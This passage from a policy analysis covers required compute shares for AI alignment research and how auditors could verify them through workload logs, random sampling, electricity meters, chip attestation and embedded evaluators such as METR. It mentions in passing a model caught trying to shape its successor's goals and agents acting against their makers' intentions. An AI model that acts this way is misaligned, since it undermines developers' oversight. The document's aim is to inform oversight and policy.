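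The European Union comes closest to imposing a legal duty on how companies allocate compute. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter calls for companies to give the people responsible for managing severe risks adequate resources, including compute, staff, money and information. It sets no percentage, and those people include managers and internal auditors, so a company could comply without expanding its alignment research.

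Gan notes that the White House accord of September 2026 does not specify how much compute should go to safety research or which other use it should come from. Because the accord is voluntary, adding a set share for safety research would not legally bind companies, but the accord's auditors could still report whether companies met that share.

Several bills in Congress would require more disclosure. According to the Institute for Progress, the FRONTIER Act would make companies report to the Commerce Department on catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act would cover internal models that can, without prompting, "materially accelerate or automate" AI research. Congress could use the same wording to decide when a safety share applies. The Institute for Progress opposes legally requiring companies to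 publish how they divide their compute, and would rely on them to do so voluntarily.

### Could a president act without Congress?

The AI Futures Project believes the US government could already require companies to slow down with almost no preparation, though it accepts that some of its proposals may need Congress. A commenter on the project's blog disputes how easy this would be, arguing that no existing statute explicitly mentions compute allocation, training runs or capability limits, so a president would probably have to use emergency economic powers or the Defense Production Act.

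The emergency powers look weak after the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that they did not authorise peacetime tariffs. The Defense Production Act is a better fit, because it lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence, and lawyers could describe compute as any of the three. But the government would have to argue that alignment research serves national defence, and according to the reader, no president has used either law to slow a technology. An order under either law reserving a share for alignment research would face immediate lawsuits, and a later president could cancel it.

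### Electricity as a lever

A government that controls power connections can impose a much stronger penalty than SB 53's fines. At xAI's price, renting the chips that one megawatt can run would cost up to $45 million a year, so a company refused 100 MW could have to pay up to $4.5 billion a year for replacement compute, if it could find any. A state could offer faster grid connections or building permits to companies that met a safety share, and refuse them to companies that did not.

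Several places already attach conditions to power for data centres:

- Texas lets its grid operator cut off new users of 75 MW or more in an emergency, under a 2025 law.
- Ohio regulators approved rules in 2025 that make large new data centres pay for at least 85 percent of the power they reserve, whether or not they use it.
- Germany's 2023 energy efficiency law sets efficiency targets for new data centres and requires them to reuse some of their waste heat.
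- Singapore paused new data centres, then in 2022 invited companies to compete for a small amount of capacity. It judged them on energy efficiency and on what they would contribute to the economy.

None of these conditions concerns AI safety, and no grid or permit rule appears to. Singapore's is the closest precedent because, when power was short, the government chose among companies partly by how they would use it. The other conditions deal with costs and strain on the grid, which energy regulators already have the authority and staff to handle.

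A condition on a single site would be easy to evade. Suppose the example company wants a new 200 MW data centre, and the state requires a quarter of the site's compute to go to safety research. The company can move its existing 50 MW of safety jobs to the new site and use the freed capacity elsewhere for training, meeting the condition without adding any safety research. A useful condition would have to cover all of the company's compute, including sites in other states and rented chips.

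A cloud provider often holds the grid connection while the AI company only rents the chips, so the provider would have to write the condition into the rental contract. Some data centres run on their own gas plants, so a state would have to attach the condition to building or environmental permits instead. An electricity regulator has no expertise in judging alignment research, but it could accept a certificate from CAISI or an approved auditor.

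Conditions on new connections also have the least effect under a strict cap. A company that cannot get more power has no application to attach conditions to, so the government could act only on permits for existing sites or contracts due for renewal. Conditions on new connections work best while power is scarce but supply is still growing, as in late 2026. The Institute for Progress would resist using the shortage this way, because it wants Congress to expand electricity supply and speed up data-centre construction to preserve the American lead.

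### Objections to a required share

Companies could move their computing abroad. They can't move a large data centre quickly, but they could rent foreign chips, and a power cap at home would already give them a reason to. Basing the required share on a company's worldwide compute would remove most of the benefit of moving only its computing, as long as the company still had its headquarters or main customers in the country. A grid condition applied to each site would not cover computing done abroad.

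Any percentage looks arbitrary, and the proposals range from 5 percent to a third without evidence that any of them is right. Gan's results suggest that lawmakers could instead choose a share by judging how much lost service and delay to accept, which is easier for them than estimating the productivity of alignment research. In the version where customers can later use all the freed compute, the share chosen in advance is 14.5 percent if customers may lose 11.5 percent of their service during the period. It rises to 30.5 percent if they may lose three times as much service, and to 41.5 percent if they may lose six times as much. Different assumptions about how customers value service would change these shares.

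The most serious objection is that companies could use the required compute and learn little. A required share of compute measures effort, so a company could meet it with weak projects, duplicated experiments or large tests whose results nobody reads. A compute rule also does not address particular failures. For example, it would not make a company stop using a model caught trying to shape its successor's goals.

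A limit on risk would address this more directly. The AI Futures Project would eventually prefer to have outside assessors estimate each company's chance of causing a catastrophe and to cap that chance at roughly 1 percent a month. Companies could meet the limit by any method that worked, including safer but more expensive model designs. But the estimates would depend on judgment, so companies would try to influence them, and a government could use them to punish a firm it disliked. Required compute shares apply to every company in the same way, and violations are easier to prove. The group also thinks risk limits may not reward long-term alignment research, because they apply to near-term danger. A small minimum compute share would therefore have some value even alongside a risk limit.

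A government could also pay for the research instead of requiring it. The Institute for Progress suggests that CAISI could subsidise compute for companies' alignment teams. But the $84 million a year it proposes for the whole of CAISI would rent only about 1,700 H100-equivalents at xAI's price, or about 2 MW. Matching even a modest required share would take billions of dollars in subsidies.

### After the November elections

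The 2026 midterm elections made federal action on AI more likely, but they did not make a binding compute share more likely. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, reports that Democrats will hold at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. An AI bill would therefore need at least four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster, a tactic for blocking bills by extending debate. Wiblin thinks winning those votes is probably possible, since several Republican senators already want rules for AI and four in five Americans support keeping safety rules even if they slow development.

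President Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even if every Democrat voted for a bill, it would still need 11 Republicans in the Senate and 40 in the House. Wiblin doubts that a strong bill could get those votes at the current level of public concern. He advocates such rules, so his doubt is more credible than his optimism about the filibuster.

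The narrower measures that Wiblin thinks might win large majorities are protecting models from theft, tightening export controls on chips, protecting whistleblowers and reporting incidents. They do not include a safety share. Congress could also add money for CAISI to the annual defence bill, which is hard for a president to veto, and use hearings to ask companies under oath how much compute they use to train new models. The answers would give legislators a starting point for setting a share, which companies' voluntary figures do not yet provide.

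States can act sooner than the federal government. Wiblin wants California to take large steps while Congress is stuck, and SB 53 gives it a law to amend. Requiring companies to include a compute disclosure in their frameworks would be a modest change, but a minimum share for alignment research would be a much larger one that companies would probably challenge in court. Over the next two years, disclosure is therefore a more realistic goal than a required percentage, at both the state and federal level.

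A serious accident could change this quickly. Wiblin expects that the public would then want a simple rule, with "ban superintelligence" as the likely slogan, which would not specify how to divide chips. He urges people to draft careful legislation in advance. The Institute for Progress worries about crude measures such as a recently proposed ban on AI data centres. A ban on new data centres would in effect create a national power cap, but unless it also required a share for safety, companies could divide the remaining compute as they liked.

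## How could an outsider check that the share was spent?

Anthropic counted its own compute in July and decided for itself which work was safety research. To confirm a figure like that, an outsider has to establish that the company counted all its compute and that it labelled the work honestly. Evidence that settles one question may not help with the other. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre similarly treats checking a training run's declared compute and searching for undeclared runs as separate problems.

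In the method that Dean and Larsen published in November 2026, the company logs all its work, sorts it into categories and publishes the totals, which a third party then verifies.

### From a log entry to a published share

The company starts with a database that has an entry for every workload, meaning any job that occupies chips. Each entry gives the chip-hours, the type of chip and the time. For a research job, Dean and Larsen also want the owner's name, the code, the datasets, the agent that launched the job and any jobs it launched. For customer traffic, the company records the account, the model that answered, the amount of text and whether it later trains on that text. The entry for a monitoring job links to the work it monitors.

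An auditor can use these details in the log to trace a project. Suppose the company counts 10 MW used for hacking tests as safety research. The auditor finds the project's owner and code in the log, follows the links to the agents that wrote the tests, and then searches later training jobs for the tests' dataset. If the next model was trained on that dataset, the project also advanced capabilities, even if its owner labeled it safety research.

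The log has one gap that the company can't close by itself. Some business customers have agreements under which the company keeps no copy of their conversations, so an auditor would see how much text passed through these accounts but not what it was about. The company could run its own research through such an account and record it as customer service.

The company then converts all chip-hours to one unit, such as H100-hours, and the total depends on the ratio it chooses for each type of chip. A job that runs on 1,000 new chips for 48 hours counts as 120,000 H100-hours if the company rates each chip as 2.5 H100s, but 96,000 if it rates each as 2. A company whose capabilities researchers use the newest chips could make their share look smaller by underrating those chips, and outsiders could correct this only if the ratios were public.

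After people and AI classifiers have sorted the jobs and the company has estimated its idle compute, it publishes the result. Dean and Larsen suggest a compute disclosure every two weeks, which for the example company would cover about 300 million H100-hours. The disclosure would include the shares, the method, likely mistakes, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. The company would also describe perhaps 30 projects that are not capabilities research, chosen at random, with larger projects more likely to be chosen.

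A sample of 30 catches large-scale mislabelling quickly. If a tenth of the compute in this category went to capabilities research, 96 percent of samples would include at least one capabilities project. If only 2 percent did, the chance of finding one would be about 45 percent in one report and 97 percent over six reports, provided that the samples were independent.

The sample is much worse at measuring how large the problem is. If reviewers rejected 3 of the 30 projects, the true proportion of mislabelled compute could be from about 2 to 27 percent. Reviewers may also miss mislabelled projects, because a company will describe its own work favourably. An auditor who inspected the code and data behind each description would catch more of them than a reader of the published report.

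### Where a report could go wrong

An auditor who samples jobs from the log will miss any job that was never logged. To find unlogged jobs, the auditor has to start from the chips, for example by choosing machines and hours at random and checking which log entry covers each one. The same test would catch working chips that the company had counted as idle.

Besides misclassified capabilities work, Dean and Larsen worry most about work done on outside compute. A supplier might generate training data on its own chips, leaving the AI company with no workload to log. They want each report to state explicitly that the company is not using outside compute this way. Executives would then have to find out whether it is, because leaving such work out would make the report false, not just incomplete.

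They do not think the four steps are enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error near 6 percent even under that pressure. This is an estimate, and no company is known to have run the full system. It relies on assumptions about how much outside compute auditors would find and how many mislabelled projects reviewers would recognise, and nobody has data on either.

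### What a 6 percent error would hide

A 6 percent error could mean 6 percent of all compute or 6 percent of the reported figure. The first reading is more natural because Dean and Larsen mainly want to know how much capabilities research a company could conceal. At the example company, that error would be 60 MW, more than the safety team's 50 MW. The table compares the two readings.

| Safety share in the report | True share if the error is 6 points of all compute | True share if the error is 6 percent of the figure |
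|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0–11% | 4.7–5.3% |
| 10% | 4–16% | 9.4–10.6% |
| 15% | 9–21% | 14.1–15.9% |
| 25% | 19–31% | 23.5–26.5% |

On the wider reading, a company that gave its safety researchers nothing could report 5 percent and pass the audit. Anthropic's present share, about 4 percent of all its compute, is also too small for this method to confirm. A company that reported 25 percent would have to be giving at least 19 percent, nearly four times what the example company gives now. This method could check the AI Futures Project's later minimum of 25 percent but could barely check its starting minimum of 5 percent. The project's requirement that companies publish their safety results would help with the smaller figure, because outsiders could at least judge whether the published work was worth 50 MW.

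Outsiders can verify a change in the alignment share more easily than the share itself if the company makes the same errors in every report. An error that adds three percentage points to every reported share cancels out when readers compare one report with the next. A company that wanted to deceive readers would vary its errors between reports, which would make the comparison misleading.

A limit on capabilities research has the opposite problem, because the same error does more damage as the limit gets stricter. Suppose the example company must keep capabilities research to 200 MW but hides another 60 MW. By Gan's equation, with flat compute, the hidden power would cut the delay to the 18-month period from 10.5 months to 7.0. Under the AI Futures Project's rule, which leaves 50 MW for capabilities research plus spillover worth another 50 MW, it would cut the delay from 22 months to 14.

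### What an electricity meter adds

The utility records how much electricity a site uses, so an auditor can get that figure without relying on the AI company. The number of calculations a given chip performs is roughly proportional to the energy it uses, as Westenberg notes in *Is Compute the New Oil?* The auditor can therefore estimate how much compute the site could have supplied and compare it with the log.

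Suppose the example company's working chips draw their full 1,000 MW for a day. At Epoch AI's ratio, they can supply about 21.5 million H100-hours. If the log adds up to only 19.3 million, about 100 MW is unexplained. The company would have to show that some chips were waiting for data or running slowly, or admit that it had left work out of the log. A false idle figure would also stand out, because an idle chip draws much less power than a working one.

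This check is most useful under a power cap, because a company that can add capacity every month can explain a rising meter reading as the result of new machines. A capped company has a known maximum, so any power it uses for unlogged work leaves less for logged work.

The meter is accurate, but converting its reading to compute introduces error, because some electricity goes to cooling and a chip's draw depends on the job. If the auditor's estimate of energy per H100-hour were off by 5 percent, the error would be 50 MW, as much as the safety team's whole share. The auditor also needs an inventory of the chips. By Epoch AI's figures, the equipment OpenAI added in 2025 does about twice as much computing per megawatt as its 2023 fleet, so a company could hide half of its new chips' work by listing them as old ones, even if the meter reading was correct.

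A meter also doesn't show what the chips were used for. If the example company moved 50 MW from alignment research to training a stronger model, its electricity use would stay the same.

The electricity used by rented chips is recorded on another company's meter. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* reports that one broker that vets data centres for AI companies found servers running in what seemed to be a converted chicken coop. Sites this small are a minor problem for an audit of a frontier company, because hiding 60 MW would mean hiding about 54,000 H100-equivalents. Lawfare, a legal and national security publication, says large AI projects are detectable because they concentrate thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use a lot of power. A company would be more likely to hide 60 MW through an ordinary rental contract in the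 name of a partner or supplier, which an auditor would find sooner by checking contracts and payments than by searching for data centres.

### Telling training from inference

Electricity use can suggest what kind of work a site is doing, but not its purpose. In a large training run, thousands of chips repeatedly calculate together and then pause to exchange results, so the site's power draw rises and falls around a high average that can last for weeks. Serving customers produces a less regular draw that follows their working day. With frequent readings, an auditor could probably recognise a very large training run at a site that did little else.

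Power draw is a weaker clue at a company that mixes training and inference. Operators smooth out swings in power draw to protect their equipment and the grid. Research agents use inference, so the 200 MW of agents in the earlier example would look much like customer service. Reinforcement learning combines the patterns of inference and training because the model generates huge numbers of answers and then trains on them. Safety researchers also train models, and power draw would not distinguish their runs from the capabilities team's.

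Cloud providers have better records. They bill by the chip-hour, so they know which machines a customer held and for how long, and they can measure how much data moved between the machines without reading it. Heavy traffic among thousands of chips suggests training. Because Anthropic rents from several providers, an auditor could add up the chip-hours they billed and compare the total with the company's log. This would be an independent check on the amount of compute, though the providers have their own interests. xAI rents chips to Anthropic and competes with it, so Anthropic might not want it to analyse the traffic.

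Power readings and cloud records make rules about the kind of work easier to enforce than rules about its purpose. The simplest option in the AI Futures Project's proposals is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, and one way to enforce it would be to require companies to spend all their compute on inference. The readings and records could reveal a large training run that broke this rule, but they could not confirm that 25 percent of compute went to alignment research.

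### Records that come from the chips

A company that writes its own log can falsify it. Chip-level verification would make this harder by having the hardware produce part of the record. Nvidia's H100 and its successors already have a feature called confidential computing, intended mainly to let customers trust a cloud provider with private data. It encrypts a job while it runs and lets the chip produce a signed report of its identity and firmware. With further software, an auditor could use these reports to confirm which chips were running and that the program on them matched the one in the log.

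An auditor could also repeat a small part of the work. The company would store a digital fingerprint of the code, the data and the model at regular points in each job. The auditor would choose segments at random, rerun them on a trusted machine and compare the results. If 1 percent of the compute in the log had false entries, 300 random segments would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one. If each segment took 1,000 H100s for an hour, rerunning all 300 would use about 0.1 percent of the example company's compute for two weeks.

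Re-running jobs to check them takes little compute, but the company has to trust the auditor with its unreleased models and code, and the auditor needs a secure machine to hold them. Large jobs don't always give exactly the same result twice, so the auditor has to accept small differences without missing fraud. The auditor can't re-run customer conversations that the company has deleted.

In late 2026 this technology is still mostly in development. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues ask governments to speed up work on verification so that parties who distrust each other can make agreements, which implies that they do not consider the technology ready. No frontier company has reported using chip-level evidence to prove how it divided its compute. Anthropic would be a difficult place to start because it uses chips from four makers, and each maker's chips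 would need a comparable feature.

Even perfect chip-level evidence would not show whether the power went to alignment or capabilities research. A signed record could prove that a given program ran on 10,000 chips for a week, but someone would still have to judge whether the program made the next model safer, more capable or both.

### Reviewers inside the company

Making that judgment requires reading the code, asking researchers what they were trying to do, and checking whether the capabilities team used the result. Embedded evaluators are well placed to do this because they are outside reviewers with continuing, employee-like access to a company's systems and data. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, Amodei made them the first step of his September plan for pacing.

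Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving METR this kind of access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question these redactions without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators have less freedom, and those at the lowest of three access levels need Anthropic's approval to publish.

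METR's employees cannot see customer data, so in a compute audit they could not confirm that an account recorded as a customer was really a customer. That category takes 450 MW at the example company. They also cannot see model architecture, which would make it harder to judge whether an experiment improved the next model. Anthropic lists compute and training information among the things it considers commercially sensitive, so it would probably want to redact the evidence behind a published share.

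Critics also object that there are too few evaluators. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag (*Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). Anthropic compares its evaluators with bank examiners, but Krell points out that large banks get teams of resident examiners, who rotate and follow procedures that have been used for decades.

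He is right if the six have to review everything, but checking a sample takes far less time. If each of Dean and Larsen's 30 projects needed a full day, a fortnight's sample would take 30 person-days, half of what six people have in that time. But METR's staff are at Anthropic to assess risk in general, and an audit of this size would leave them much less time for their other work.

Another weakness, CNA notes, is that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it free access to their models. An evaluator that published an embarrassing number would still risk losing that access unless a law or regulator guaranteed it.

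### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A separate METR project gives the best evidence so far of what an outside reviewer can learn about a frontier company's research. Between mid-August and late October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models. METR's list of sources, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, included benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of training compute in many areas, spending on AI agents over time, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information that it considered too sensitive.

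METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It saw no convincing evidence that a shortage of data, algorithmic ideas, or compute for training and experiments would hold Anthropic back within 12 months, but its view of these bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detail.

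Readers can check little of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. The public version, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. As a result, METR wrote, "the public must rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster.

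Anthropic could redact any non-public information from that assessment. The embedded arrangement should give it less room to do so, since it allows only narrowly defined redactions. METR also met less secrecy in its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risk of agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI acting against their makers' intentions. METR reported no important redactions beyond those it marked. Companies seem more willing to share evidence about dangerous behaviour than about what makes their research fast, and compute allocation is closer to the second kind.

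Heavy redaction could harm a report on the safety share less than it harmed METR's estimate. Anthropic has already published its percentage, so it can't treat that number as secret. An auditor could confirm or dispute the percentage, and report how many sampled projects it rejected, without publishing the total compute or describing any project. Readers would have to trust the auditor's judgment, but on a much simpler question.

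The case for outside access is strongest where METR could compare what Anthropic published with what it kept private. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said it had plausibly exceeded that. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

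The public statement may have been accurate, but it still misled readers. A compute disclosure could do the same. A company might correctly report that safety's share had risen to 10 percent without mentioning that most of the increase was monitoring. Someone who had seen the log would know to ask about the monitoring.

METR has also disagreed openly with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions. Anthropic still gave METR much wider access five months later.

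### Penalties for false reports

An audit deters cheating only if the expected penalty exceeds the gain. If a company published a false report every two weeks and each one counted as a separate violation of SB 53, the maximum fines would total $26 million a year. The compute is worth far more, up to $2.25 billion a year for 50 MW at the price Anthropic pays xAI. If auditors had a 50% chance of discovering that a company had secretly moved 50 MW back to capabilities research, the penalty would have to be about $4.5 billion a year to make the move unprofitable.

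This is why Dean and Larsen want the figures to appear in financial reports or under a regulation with serious penalties. Executives of companies listed in the United States personally certify their financial reports, and knowingly certifying a false one is a crime. Investors can also sue over false statements that matter to the share price. A court might doubt that a safety share matters to the price, but it would be easier to show that the split of compute between serving customers and research does, because it determines how much of the compute bill produces revenue. Companies that sell shares already have to separate the cost of serving customers from research spending, so an auditor could check a compute disclosure against their accounts.

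Legal penalties would work mainly against deliberate lies, and less well against accidental misclassification or a group that hid work from the company's leaders. Dean and Larsen expect the legal risk to lead chief executives and boards to investigate their own companies before signing. These investigations might find more than an outside auditor could, because the investigators would know the staff and systems, but only as long as the executives wanted problems found.

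### Checks between countries

When one country checks another's companies, the auditor may be a rival government. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) counts both the amount of compute and its allocation among the things that can be verified now or in the near future. That is plausible for the amount, but checking the allocation across borders would mean giving foreign inspectors access to logs, code and staff, which no government is likely to allow at its most advanced companies.

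The same UN paper notes that compute is contested because some countries already control exports of the hardware. This also makes it hard for them to cooperate over compute, but export controls have produced some working examples of outside inspection. Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying The Stack* (2026) describes a unit of the consulting firm that serves as security consultant, approved by the US Commerce Department, for a deployment of AI chips at KAUST, a Saudi university. The firm has a commercial interest in promoting this kind of work, but its role shows that a government can have an outsider check chips abroad. The checks there are meant to keep adversaries away from the chips, which is easier to verify than the purpose of each computing job.

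A US rule of 16 November 2026 extends such checks to rented compute. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, suppliers need a licence to provide chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100-equivalents. At Epoch AI's ratio, that is less than 1 MW. The Commerce Department treats a data centre that does not answer questions about its customers as a possible violator. ChinaTalk doubts that the department will enforce the rule, but if it does, it will collect records of who rents large clusters in other countries, which auditors need to find outside compute. The rule also leaves out data centres inside the United States, so it would not help find chips that one American company secretly rented from another.

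ChinaTalk estimates that about a fifth of China's AI compute is in data centres abroad that Chinese companies use remotely. Inspecting only sites inside China would miss this compute, so an agreement between the United States and China would need cooperation from the countries that host those data centres, many of which are in Southeast Asia.

The Institute for Progress wants the US government to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and wants countries with national AI institutes to develop the technical capacity jointly. For now, two governments that distrust each other could check a limit on total electricity or on very large training runs far more easily than the share spent on safety. They could compare meter readings, chip deliveries and satellite images of large sites without reading each other's code. An agreement to spend 25 percent on alignment research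 would need reviewers trusted by both sides to work inside both countries' companies, and METR's experience shows that one American company wanted to withhold a lot even from American readers.
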